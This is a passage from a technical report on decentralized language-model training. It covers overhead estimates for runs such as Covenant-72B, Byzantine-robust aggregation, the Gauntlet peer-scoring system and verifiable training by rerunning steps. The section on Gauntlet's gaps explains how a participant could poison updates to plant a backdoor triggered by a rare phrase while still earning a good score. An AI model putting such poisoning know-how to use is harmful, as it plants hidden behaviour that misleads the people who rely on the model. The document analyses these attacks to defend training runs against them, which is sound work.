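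DeMo may explain part of this. In a controlled test by Sarfi and colleagues, with a 512-million-parameter model and 8 replicas, DeMo reached a loss of 2.83 against 2.69 for the plain run, which converts to a learning penalty of about 2.9. They were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to get good results from DeMo. But even a penalty of 2.9 would leave Consilience with slightly more effective compute than LLaMA-2-7B, so its data or training recipe must have hurt it too. Consilience was also still training.

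### Checking Covenant-72B's utilization

Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter run is the largest of the internet runs in the table, and it used about a seventh of the compute that Reflection AI used for Beam. Anyone could join without approval, but each peer needed eight B200 GPUs, which Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*, an unsigned blog post, prices at $240,000 to $320,000. At least 70 different peers took part. The network used at most 20 contributions per round, and 16.9 on average.

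Peers trained with SparseLoCo, uploaded their updates to Cloudflare's cloud storage and downloaded the other peers' updates from there. Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication per round, or 94.5% utilization. But 70 seconds is too short for the stated limits of 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up for each node. At those speeds, a peer would need 145 seconds to upload its own update and about 600 seconds to download 19 others. Communication would then take more than 12 minutes per round, and utilization would be about 62%.

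Sarfi and colleagues report that the 70 seconds was the average in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, measured on one "test node". Neither paper applies the limits per GPU. If the limits did apply per GPU, or were really in megabytes, a node with eight GPUs would need about 94 seconds.

An earlier run with 8 billion parameters and 15 peers shows a similar gap. With the same compression, the stated limits imply about 65 seconds of communication, but the reported time was 12 seconds. If bits and bytes were confused, the implied time would drop to about 8 seconds. That mistake would roughly explain both runs, but this is a guess, and the discrepancy remains unresolved.

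Even if 70 seconds is right, 94.5% overstates how busy the GPUs were. Each peer processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 inner steps. Over 20 minutes, this works out to 5.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU. Sarfi and colleagues assumed 1.8 × 10¹⁵ in a simulation with the same type of GPU. Even at half that speed, the computing would take 12 minutes and utilization would be 91%, because the same wait would be a larger share of the total time. The 20-minute window was also fixed, so if a peer finished early, its idle time would count as computing.

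The figure also leaves out interruptions to the run as a whole. The final checkpoint came after 6,190 rounds, which would take 91 days at 21 minutes and 10 seconds each. Own Your Mind dates the start to 12 September 2025, and Epoch AI described the run as still in progress on 29 December, 108 days later. If the start date is right, either the run was stopped for at least 17 days in total or its rounds took longer than reported. With 12 minutes of communication per round, the run would have taken 140 days, which is also consistent with a paper published in March 2026.

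The contributing peers used about 295,000 GPU-hours at the reported round length. But an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the network used updates from only 16.9 of them. This makes R about 1.44 in the accounting formula and raises the total to roughly 425,000 GPU-hours. The discarded work therefore added far more GPU-hours than the reported waiting time did.

Under the same settings, twenty peers at the rate calculated above provide about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, roughly 3,500 times less than a frontier data center. Epoch AI's higher estimate, an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, implies a gap of about 300-fold and a run of six days.

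Open participation also complicated the training. A plain run has a known number of machines and can keep to its schedule for lowering the learning rate. In this run, fewer peers took part than expected, so the team had to depart from its planned schedule and hold the rate flat for 13,500 inner steps to reach the token target. Later the loss stopped improving, and the team reduced the outer step size from 1 to 0.65.

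### What the benchmark scores can measure

Covenant-72B scored about as well as two older, conventionally trained models of similar size. In the table below, "annealing" means a short final training phase in which developers rapidly lower the learning rate and use better data.

| Test | Covenant-72B before annealing | Covenant-72B, final | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
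| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B used 12% less compute than K2 and 43% less than LLaMA-2-70B, but its results don't establish that distributed training leaves quality unharmed. Before the annealing phase, it was behind both of these plain runs on MMLU. Annealing then raised its score by 4.6 points with only 1.3% of the training tokens, a mix that included instructions, code and mathematics. The choice of text in the last days of training therefore changed the score by more than the final gap between the models.

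Benchmark scores also depend on how the tests are run. Sarfi and colleagues report an MMLU score of 63.9 for K2, while Lidin and colleagues report 65.5. That 1.6-point difference is as large as Covenant-72B's lead over K2.

Covenant-72B looks weaker when compared with newer, centrally trained models of similar size. Own Your Mind gives MMLU scores of about 80 for LLaMA-3-70B and 85 for Qwen2.5-72B. *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks a bit old-fashioned in 2026. The newer models had much larger training budgets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the learning penalty either.

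Measuring the overhead of training over the internet would require training the same architecture twice, once in a data center and once over the internet, with the same text, tokenizer and number of tokens. Each run would need its own well-chosen learning rate, and the data center run should use the best available optimizer. The two models should be compared by their loss on held-out text, and a few smaller data center runs would be needed to convert the difference in loss into compute. Sarfi and colleagues say that expense and logistics make an exact comparison of this kind infeasible in practice at 72 billion parameters.

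Their closest controlled test used 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas and 50 inner steps. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.34 for the plain run. By the earlier conversion, the learning penalty is about 1.2, or between 1.1 and 1.3 given the rounding. But SparseLoCo sent 6.25% of the values in that test, four times the share that Covenant-72B's peers sent. Covenant-72B also used 30 inner steps. When Sarfi and colleagues tested the smaller share with 512 million parameters and 16 replicas, the penalty was about 1.7 with 15 inner steps and more than 5 with 50.

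The penalty is usually smaller for larger models, so a penalty L between 1.2 and 1.8 is a reasonable guess for Covenant-72B. The upper end comes from the N^0.195 rule. With utilization u at 94.5%, L / u is about 1.3 to 1.9. If the stated bandwidth limits were literally true, L / u would be about 1.9 to 2.9.

### Runs that split the model

Pluralis has used its method of splitting a model by layers to train two models, one with 8 billion parameters and another with 7.5 billion, the latter on a network of volunteers. Epoch AI counts the 8-billion-parameter model among the largest decentralized pretraining runs up to the end of 2025. The method therefore works at up to eight times the size of the billion-parameter experiments described earlier. Without published utilization and a matched plain run, we can't tell from these runs how much extra compute the compressed activations require.

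### One owner, several sites

In April 2026, Google reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, with no untrusted participants (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training was more than 20 times faster than with "conventional synchronization methods". Douillard attributes the speedup to not having to wait for communication, so the baseline appears to be ordinary data parallelism over slow links rather than a plain run in one data center.

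A rough calculation shows how easily a factor of 20 can arise. A 16-bit gradient for 12 billion parameters is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 seconds to send at 5 Gbps. If computing one step takes 2 seconds, data parallelism needs 40 seconds per step, and a method that hides all the communication is 20 times faster. We can therefore infer little from the factor of 20 about the overhead multiple, which could be 1 or somewhat more.

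The method's main purpose is to tolerate faults. In earlier versions of DiLoCo, one failed or slow replica could hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) lets each group of machines, called a learner, train without waiting for the others. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the learners exchange one piece of the model at a time, but a central program collects each piece from whichever learners are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. A learner that has been down for a long time copies another learner's state and rejoins.

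The team tested this by simulating failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful training steps. With data parallelism, it spent 58% when it could continue without the failed machines and 27% when it couldn't. Douillard's announcement compares the 88% with the 27%, but the 58% is the fairer comparison.

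The run would need 66% (0.58 / 0.88) of the machine time of that better baseline, so its overhead multiple would be below 1 if the model learns just as well. At 150,000 chips, it would need 90%. The saving comes from isolating failures, which an owner could also do inside one building, so it isn't a benefit of distance.

Google's test of learning included the control that Covenant-72B lacked. On the same trillion tokens, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with eight learners and heavy simulated failures, compared with 70.1 for data parallelism without failures. This rules out a large drop in quality but doesn't establish that L is 1, because the noise in such averages could easily hide a 1% higher loss, equivalent to about 23% more compute.

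The team also tried mixing two generations of chips, with some learners at least 18% slower than others. When the central program waited for all eight learners, useful time fell to 84%. When it took updates as soon as any learner was ready, useful time was 100%, but the average text score dropped from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Giving the slower learners a short grace period kept useful time at 100% and brought the scores back to 55.3 and 37.0. Volunteers' machines differ by much more than this, so the result is more relevant to a company reusing its older chips than to a volunteer network.

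### What became of the networks

Prime Intellect followed INTELLECT-1 with a decentralized reinforcement-learning run, but Epoch AI notes that it trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting.

In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network that had coordinated its run and rewarded the participants. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Own Your Mind reports that Covenant AI accused Bittensor's founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending token payments to its projects, and that Steeves had not yet answered the allegations in detail. Bittensor's token lost about 15% of its value on the news. Participants who had bought or rented GPUs to earn such tokens faced a financial risk that GPU-hours don't measure. In July 2026, Sarfi and colleagues still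 described the 72-billion-parameter run as the largest of its kind.

Pluralis has been working on how to fund larger runs. Long and colleagues argue that contributors can recover their costs only if nobody can take a copy of the finished model. Their method regularly scrambles the weights at the boundaries between stages without changing the model's output, so pieces that a participant collects at different times don't fit together. This adds 1.6% to training time. In their tests on small models, repairing a copy assembled from these mismatched pieces took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch.

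## Guarding a run against faulty or dishonest participants

A network that accepts updates from strangers can't simply average them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine (faulty or dishonest) participant can force any fixed weighted average to any value. Suppose ten peers each send a number for one model weight, and the nine honest numbers add up to 9. A dishonest peer who wants the average to be −5 sends −59, and can do the same for every other weight at once.

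The operators can have several machines do the same work and compare the results, which raises R in the accounting formula. Or they can do the work once and limit the harm from a bad update. This avoids the duplicate work but makes the combined update noisier or slightly wrong.

### How many machines it takes

The classical theorems concern n machines that must agree on one value although f of them may be Byzantine, meaning faulty or dishonest in arbitrary ways. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* showed that without signatures this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the machines are honest, so n must be at least 3f + 1. Digital signatures remove this limit if messages always arrive within a known time. The internet doesn't guarantee that, and *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* proved that without such a guarantee the limit applies even with signatures.

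Their proof is easy to follow for f = 1. Three machines, A, B and C, must choose between 0 and 1.

- Everyone starts with 0 and C is silent. C may have crashed, so A and B can't wait for it and must choose 0.
- Everyone starts with 1 and A is silent. B and C must choose 1.
- A starts with 0, C starts with 1, and messages between them are slow. B is dishonest and treats A as in the first case and C as in the second. A chooses 0, C chooses 1, and agreement has failed.

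A fourth machine solves the problem, and Castro and Liskov (1999) explain why in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. If up to f of n machines are faulty, the group must be able to act on n − f answers, because f machines may never reply. But the silent machines may be honest and merely slow, so f of the answers received may be false. The honest answers are then sure to outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. With four machines, one of which may be faulty, three answers are enough because at least two of them are honest.

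Executing requests takes fewer machines than agreeing on their order. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) uses 3f + 1 machines to agree on the order but only 2f + 1 to execute the requests. To tolerate one faulty executor (f = 1), three machines run the same training step, and any two matching results must include one from an honest machine. With only two executors, a mismatch would not show which was wrong unless a referee re-ran the disputed step.

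If every machine both votes and trains, R is therefore 4 at f = 1 and 7 at f = 2. If the two jobs are separate, R is 3 at f = 1 and 5 at f = 2.

### Agreement is cheap, copying is not

The agreement itself adds almost no overhead. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, one machine sends a proposed request to the others. Each of those machines sends all the rest a message accepting the proposal, and then every machine sends all the rest a message that it is ready to commit. With 100 machines, this takes 99 + 99 × 99 + 100 × 99 = 19,800 messages. The request is sent separately, so each message needs only a hash of it (a short fingerprint), a few numbers and a signature. If each message is about 200 bytes, they total about 4 megabytes across the whole network.

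If 100 peers each upload an update the size of Covenant-72B's, about 2 gigabytes, they upload about 200 gigabytes in total per round. Agreeing on a list of the hashes of all 100 updates would add about 0.002% to that traffic.

The number of messages grows with the square of the number of machines. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable, since Dolev and Reischuk proved that n machines, of which up to f are faulty, must exchange on the order of n × f signatures in the worst case. But even with 10,000 machines, each would send only about 4 megabytes. A small committee could also vote on everyone's behalf, because the voters don't have to be the machines that train.

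The expense comes from running second and third copies of the training. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such copying defeats the purpose of distributing the work. Castro and Liskov's protocol also requires every copy to give exactly the same result, so the GPUs would have to add numbers in a fixed order.

### Gradient coding

Work can be copied without every machine doing all of it. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) divides the machines into groups of 2s + 1, where s is the number of bad machines in the whole network. All the machines in a group compute the same gradients, and each group works on different data. A server takes the majority result from each group and adds up these results. With 99 machines and s = 1, there are 33 groups of three, so R is 3 and the batch is still spread 33 ways.

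The resulting model is identical to one trained without an attacker, so the learning penalty L doesn't change. In tests on image models, DRACO always reached the attack-free model, while some runs with median-based rules failed to converge. Chen and colleagues also proved that exact recovery requires at least 2s + 1 copies of each gradient.

The number s has to count every bad machine in the network, because in the worst case they are all in one group. With 10 bad machines, R is 21. Drawing small groups at random doesn't solve this. If 10 of 99 machines collude and the server draws new groups of three every round, at least one group has a dishonest majority in about 65% of rounds.

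Majority voting also works poorly with the long rounds of DiLoCo and SparseLoCo. Group members would have to round every result identically through 30 or more inner steps, because a tiny difference in the first step changes all the later ones.

### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation copies nothing. It replaces the average with a rule that a minority can't push very far. These are the best-known rules:

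- The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value for each weight separately.
- The **trimmed mean** drops the f highest and f lowest values for each weight and averages the rest.
- **Krum**, by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors and uses only the update with the lowest score. It requires n > 2f + 2, so at least five participants for f = 1.
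- **Centered clipping**, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed, starts from a guess such as the previous round's result. It shortens any update that lies further than a set radius from the guess, and then averages.

Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise exploit them. If the rule picked the update closest to all the others, one attacker could send an extreme update to shift the center, and the second could submit an update at the new center and have it selected.

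In this example, five participants each send a value for one weight. The four honest ones send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1. The fifth first sends an absurd value, −20, and then a plausible one, 0.75. Clipping starts from 0.9 with a radius of 0.5.

| Rule | Result if the attacker sends −20 | Result if the attacker sends 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.12 | 1.03 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
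| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Centered clipping | 0.94 | 1.01 |

Every robust rule withstands the absurd value. With the plausible value, the plain average comes closest to 1.1. Krum does worst because the plausible value, 0.75, is close to the low honest value of 0.8 and so improves that value's score.

These rules take little compute in this setting. For 20 updates of 72 billion values, Krum needs 190 distances, or about 4 × 10¹³ operations, compared with the roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP that one Covenant-72B peer did per round. Chen and colleagues wrote that computing a median could take longer than computing the gradients, but they were considering aggregation after every batch.

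### What the rules cost instead

Every participant's work costs money, even if the rule discards it. Krum keeps one update out of n, so a network of 20 peers would have an R of 20. Engineers therefore prefer MultiKrum, which averages the n − f updates with the best scores. With n = 20 and f = 4, its R is 20/16 = 1.25. The median uses every update but is noisier than the plain average. If the noise follows a bell curve and there are many updates, the median needs about 1.57 times as many to match the average's precision. The extra noise matters less when the batch is so large that the gradient has little noise to begin with.

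Attackers add error on top of the noise. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the error of the trimmed mean, up to constants and slowly growing factors, as

α / √n + 1 / √(nm)

where α is the share of bad machines, m is the number of machines and n is, in this formula only, the number of data points per machine. The second term is the error that remains when everyone is honest. With 100 machines and 10% of them bad, the two terms are equal. The error doubles, and undoing that would take four times the data. The hidden constants could change this figure a great deal, but it shows that a rule without copies can end up as expensive as copying.

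Some of the loss occurs even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the median, Krum and similar rules estimate the middle of the updates, which differs from the average when the noise is lopsided. In one of their examples, the average is 1.5 and the median is 1.26, however many samples there are. In another, half of the training images show one digit and a quarter show a second. The rules keep selecting gradients from those two classes, and the model never learns the other eight. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that language tasks tend to have lopsided noise.

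An attacker can do more damage with small, persistent errors than with extreme values. Its values, like the 0.75 above, stay within the normal spread but always err in the same direction. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule that uses only data from the current round leaves a permanent error proportional to the attackers' share and to the variance of the gradients.

The proposed remedy is momentum. Each participant sends a running average of its own gradients, which largely cancels the random noise in honest gradients but preserves an attacker's steady bias. If the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, the variance from honest noise falls by a factor of 19, so an attacker must stay within a range about 4.4 times narrower to avoid detection.

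This defense needs participants to keep the same identity. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no algorithm converges if a different set of participants can be bad in each round, and they suggest registering everyone in advance, which a permissionless network can't do. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) studies participants who switch between good and bad behavior, and points out that a participant's earlier misconduct can keep affecting the result after the participant has turned honest.

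### The error floor when data differ

Participants may also disagree for an innocent reason, which is that they hold different data. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by a coefficient, the largest possible value of

(distance from the honest average)² / (variance of the honest updates)

and show that no rule can bring it below f / (n − 2f).

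A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 20 participants send updates, 4 of which may be bad. Sixteen send 0 and four send 1. If the four who sent 1 are the attackers, all the honest updates are 0 and the rule should return 0. But those four may be honest, and four of those who sent 0 may be lying. The rule receives the same updates in both cases, so it returns 0 again, although the honest average is now 4/16 = 0.25. The squared error is 0.0625 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so the ratio is 1/3, which equals 4 / (20 − 8).

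If everyone trains on samples of the same text, the honest updates differ only by noise, and larger batches shrink the error. But when a group of hospitals trains a model on their own patients, the honest updates also differ because the patients do. This leaves a minimum error that extra compute can't remove, so no value of L or R describes it properly.

Practical rules have coefficients well above the theoretical minimum. For the same 20 participants, the bounds of Bareilles and colleagues put MultiKrum's coefficient between 1.3 and 4.4, and Krum's between 1.3 and 7.8. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had given Krum an upper bound of 8. Bareilles and colleagues were also the first to prove that MultiKrum is robust, although it had been in use for years.

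Model size may add to the problem. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters, if the noise is assumed only to be bounded in every direction. For 72 billion parameters, the square root is about 270,000. Real updates are surely far from this worst case, but the proofs guarantee little for large models.

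### Local steps and compressed updates

Most of these results assume that participants send complete gradients after every step. In a run over the internet, participants send a small part of a pseudo-gradient about once every 30 steps, so the older rules can't be applied without changes.

Covenant-72B's peers sent 1 value in 64. If they chose positions independently, each weight would receive a nonzero value from an average of about 0.3 of 20 peers. The coordinate-wise median would then be 0 almost everywhere, and the model would stop learning. The distance between two updates with no positions in common grows with their size, so Krum would favor the smallest update, and an attacker could get its update chosen by sending almost nothing. Peers' choices overlap in practice, which reduces both effects by an amount that would have to be measured.

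Recent theory tackles compression with rules designed for it. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) proves convergence when the step size is at most

(share of values sent) / (23,200 × the maximum curvature of the loss)

Sending 1 value in 64 thus cuts the guaranteed step size 64-fold. No one would train with steps that small, so the proof shows that the combination can work but is little guide to its overhead in practice. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) adds a second layer of momentum and a technique for reducing noise, and assumes that honest participants' data differ by a limited amount. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) covers training in which only some participants join each round and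 send compressed differences between successive gradients.

*Bant* (2025) gives each participant a trust score based on a trial function, and Covenant AI used a similar method in practice. The paper's analysis also covers local steps, in which participants train alone between exchanges, and finds that convergence worsens in proportion to the length of the round.

### Gauntlet: scoring updates by their effect

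Covenant AI filtered its run with a system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. A validator, which is a machine that judges the other participants, tries out updates to see whether they improve the model:

LossScore = loss(θ) − loss(θ − βΔ)

Here θ is the shared model, Δ is one peer's update, and the validator measures both losses on the same random sample of text. The step size β is smaller than the one used in training because a single peer's update is noisier than the average of many.

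The scores vary from round to round even when a peer's behavior doesn't change. The validator therefore uses them only to rank the few peers it tests in a round, and feeds the ranks into a rating system made for multiplayer games. In simulations, the rating of a peer that trained on twice as much text rose clearly above that of a standard peer, and the rating of a peer whose model was three rounds out of date fell.

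A peer can get a high LossScore without doing any training by copying another peer's upload. To catch this, the validator assigns each peer its own portion of text. An update trained on that portion should help more there than on other text. The validator records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average, which stays near zero for a copier. The peer's final score is this average multiplied by its rating, so copying earns little. The same test makes it unprofitable to register twice and upload one update under both names.

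Other checks take less compute and cover many more peers. The validator checks that an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a couple of values from each part of the peer's model with the corresponding values in its own. Each failure multiplies the peer's running average by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to about 24% of its earlier value.

Gauntlet also limits the size of each update. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, it divided each update by its own length. In Covenant-72B, it scaled updates relative to the median length.

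### The hidden cost of filtering

The scoring itself takes little compute. Suppose a validator tests five peers per round, as in the smaller run, each on 100,000 assigned and 100,000 random tokens, before and after the update. That is 2 million tokens at 2 FLOP per parameter. Covenant-72B's contributors trained on about 200 million tokens per round at 6 FLOP per parameter. The checking cost is

v = (2 million × 2) / (200 million × 6) ≈ 0.3%

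Rejected work adds far more overhead. Covenant-72B's R is about 1.44 because peers submitted 24.4 updates in an average round and the network used 16.9. Part of this surplus is deliberate, as Lidin and colleagues designed the rewards to attract slightly more peers than the 20 places available, so that a replacement was ready when someone left. But the 20-place cap can't explain all of it, because the network rejected an average of 7.5 updates per round while 3.1 places stayed empty. Many of those updates must have failed the checks or scored badly.

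The figure of 1.44 counts a rejected peer as using as much hardware as an accepted one. A copier may have left its GPUs idle or rented them out, which would make the true R lower. The figure also leaves out peers that trained but missed the upload entirely, which would make the true R higher. It is still the best available figure for planning an open network, and it is less than half the R of 3 for full replication.

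### What a good score leaves open

Gauntlet's designers acknowledge two gaps: the scoring may miss some malicious behavior, and a single bad update can enter the average before the validator lowers the sender's score. The second gap was large in the smaller run, where the network averaged together 15 updates per round and the validator scored at most five, so at least two-thirds entered the average without a loss score for that round.

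They reply that normalization limits the effect of any one update. They also applied only the sign of each entry in the combined update, which bounds the size of the final step. Normalization did not harm learning in their simulations with honest peers, and in practice it greatly reduced the influence of bad peers. They avoided more elaborate robust rules because many add significant overhead or slow learning.

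This is a reasonable defense against crude sabotage but a weaker one against a patient attacker. A peer that contributes one-seventeenth of the average can still push in the same direction every round, and an attacker with five identities contributes almost 30%. Covenant-72B also dropped the sign step, because SparseLoCo applies the averaged values themselves.

Backdoors are harder to rule out. An attacker could train a model to misbehave only when a rare phrase appears. The phrase would almost never occur in the validator's random sample, so an update trained on both the backdoor and ordinary text would earn a good score. Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors as an open problem for robust aggregation too.

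In the smaller run, the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the official copies of the model and the list of accepted peers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues say that future versions could decentralize this role. Doing so would add little overhead, because only the scoring needs to be duplicated. At 0.3% each, four validators would bring v to just over 1%.

Fake identities are a deeper problem, because every theorem in this section assumes a limit on the number of bad participants, and an attacker can choose that number where registration is free. Gauntlet's main defense is to square the scores before dividing up the rewards. If scores were proportional to hardware, ten GPUs working as one peer would earn ten times as much as the same GPUs split among ten peers. This discourages people who want the reward from creating fake identities, but it may not deter an attacker who wants to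 damage the model.

*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) examines what a payment rule can guarantee when creating an identity costs nothing and scores are noisy. It also describes an older contest design in which participants post a deposit and lose money if their update raises the loss. Deposits would make sabotage expensive, but in Gauntlet honest peers would sometimes lose theirs through bad luck, because scores vary with the text the validator happens to pick. The older contest avoided this problem because the same update always received the same score.

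Finally, a good score doesn't show how a peer produced its update. The designers intended this so that peers could use more data or better settings than the standard script uses. This freedom is a drawback for an outsider who needs to know which data and which program went into a model, because someone then has to rerun parts of the training to find out.

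## Checking training by running parts of it again

A checker who has the starting weights, the program and the text can repeat any stretch of a training run and compare results. Repeating a step takes about as much computation as the original did, so the checking cost v in the accounting formula is roughly

v ≈ recording cost + share of steps rerun × number of checkers

Recording a training run means saving and fingerprinting its state so that a checker can start in the middle. If recording costs little, one checker who reruns 5% of the steps adds about 5% to the cost of training. But comparing the checker's results with the recorded ones is only straightforward if two machines that run the same steps correctly get the same result, and different types of machine usually don't.

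### Why honest machines disagree

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a machine rounds to three significant digits after every addition and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right. The first addition gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

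*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 are added in two different orders. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two sums differ by about 0.000002. They happen to lie where 16-bit rounding switches from down to up, so in 16 bits one sum becomes 23.375 and the other 23.390625, a difference about 8,000 times larger.

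A GPU splits each long sum among thousands of threads, and different GPU models split it differently. *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore distinguishes determinism, a machine repeating its own results, from reproducibility on other hardware. Srivastava and colleagues trained two small models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Each type repeated its own results exactly, but the weights on different types diverged further as training went on, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced.

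A checker can get around this by making all machines add in the same order, copying the trainer's rounding, or accepting results that are close enough.

### Refereed disputes

Gensyn, a company that builds a network for renting out untrusted GPUs, chose a fixed order of addition. It relies on the dispute procedure from the first section, in which a referee reruns only the step where two parties first disagree. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted this procedure to neural networks. With two trainers, it works like this:

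1. Both trainers run the whole job and save, say, 20 checkpoints. Each sends the referee a hash of every checkpoint.
2. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which the hashes differ. The trainers rerun only the stretch before it, with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until a single step remains.
3. The trainers rerun that step and hash the inputs and outputs of every operator, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operator on which they differ.
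4. If the trainers disagree about the model's structure or an operator's inputs, the referee can tell from the model's specification and the earlier hashes who is wrong. If they disagree only about the output, the referee runs that one operator.

Trainers rerun steps only if there is a dispute. In a job of 8,000 steps, each trainer would rerun 400 steps and then 20, or 5.25% of the job. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. Storing 20 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 640 gigabytes for the weights alone, at 32 bits per weight. With 100 checkpoints, the rerun shrinks to about 1% of the job, but storage grows to 3.2 terabytes.

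An honest trainer always wins such a dispute, but if all the trainers are dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result. If 20% of the trainers in a network are dishonest and each job goes to three trainers chosen at random, all three are dishonest in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. A majority vote among the same three also takes three times the compute, but it fails whenever at least two are dishonest, which happens in 10.4% of cases.

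The 0.8% applies to each draw. If the network cuts a long run into 1,000 pieces and draws three new executors for each, the chance that at least one piece goes to three dishonest executors is 99.97%. Both figures hold only if an attacker can't raise the 20% by registering more identities.

### What a fixed order costs

Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library to make different GPUs produce identical results. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms. RepOps computes many entries in parallel but adds the terms of each one in a fixed order, which leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused. With RepOps, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374% longer on a smaller T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices, took 126% longer.

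With two trainers and a 67% slowdown, the overhead multiple is 2 × 1.67 = 3.3. This is too low for a comparison with a modern plain run, because RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, and Arun and colleagues compared it with other 32-bit programs. An A100's peak speed in 16-bit matrix arithmetic is 16 times its ordinary 32-bit speed, so switching to RepOps would slow a company that trains in 16 bits by far more than 67%.

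Fixed-order arithmetic now slows training much less than it used to. In January, *DASH* (2026) reported a throughput loss of up to 37.9% in the backward pass of attention. By September, *FoldAttention* (2026) reported a deterministic training step for a 1-billion-parameter Llama that took within 0.5% of the usual time. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's training software is deterministic from end to end, so the approach also works for frontier models.

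Deterministic training is enough if the checker has the same type of GPU. For mixed hardware, *CertiSum* (2026) reports training that matches bit for bit on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, even when the model is split among GPUs differently. It relies on MXFP4, a 4-bit number format. Products of such short numbers have so few digits that a 32-bit sum can often hold their total exactly. Without rounding, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. CertiSum identifies when this holds and uses exact arithmetic otherwise.

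CertiSum's training was often faster than 16-bit training, but this comparison favors CertiSum because 4-bit training without the guarantee is also fast. Still, the slowdown that raised Verde's multiple to 3.3 may now be avoidable, and the multiple with two executors could come close to the minimum of 2. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce a GPU's matrix arithmetic exactly on ordinary processors, which would let a referee check an operator without owning that GPU.

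### Copying the trainer's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues let GPUs add numbers in different orders, but have the trainer compute each layer in 64 bits and round the result to 32. Two GPUs' results differ only in the last of the 64 bits, so they nearly always round to the same 32-bit number. When a result is close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer logs which way it rounded these results, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

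This method gave identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types, on an image model with 23 million parameters and on GPT-2 with 117 million. The trainer needed 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual time and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. If the auditor repeats the whole run, training and auditing together take 2.5 to 3.1 times the usual time. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the increase to writing the log to disk and list the slowness of higher-precision training as a separate limitation, so the total is probably higher when compared with an ordinary run.

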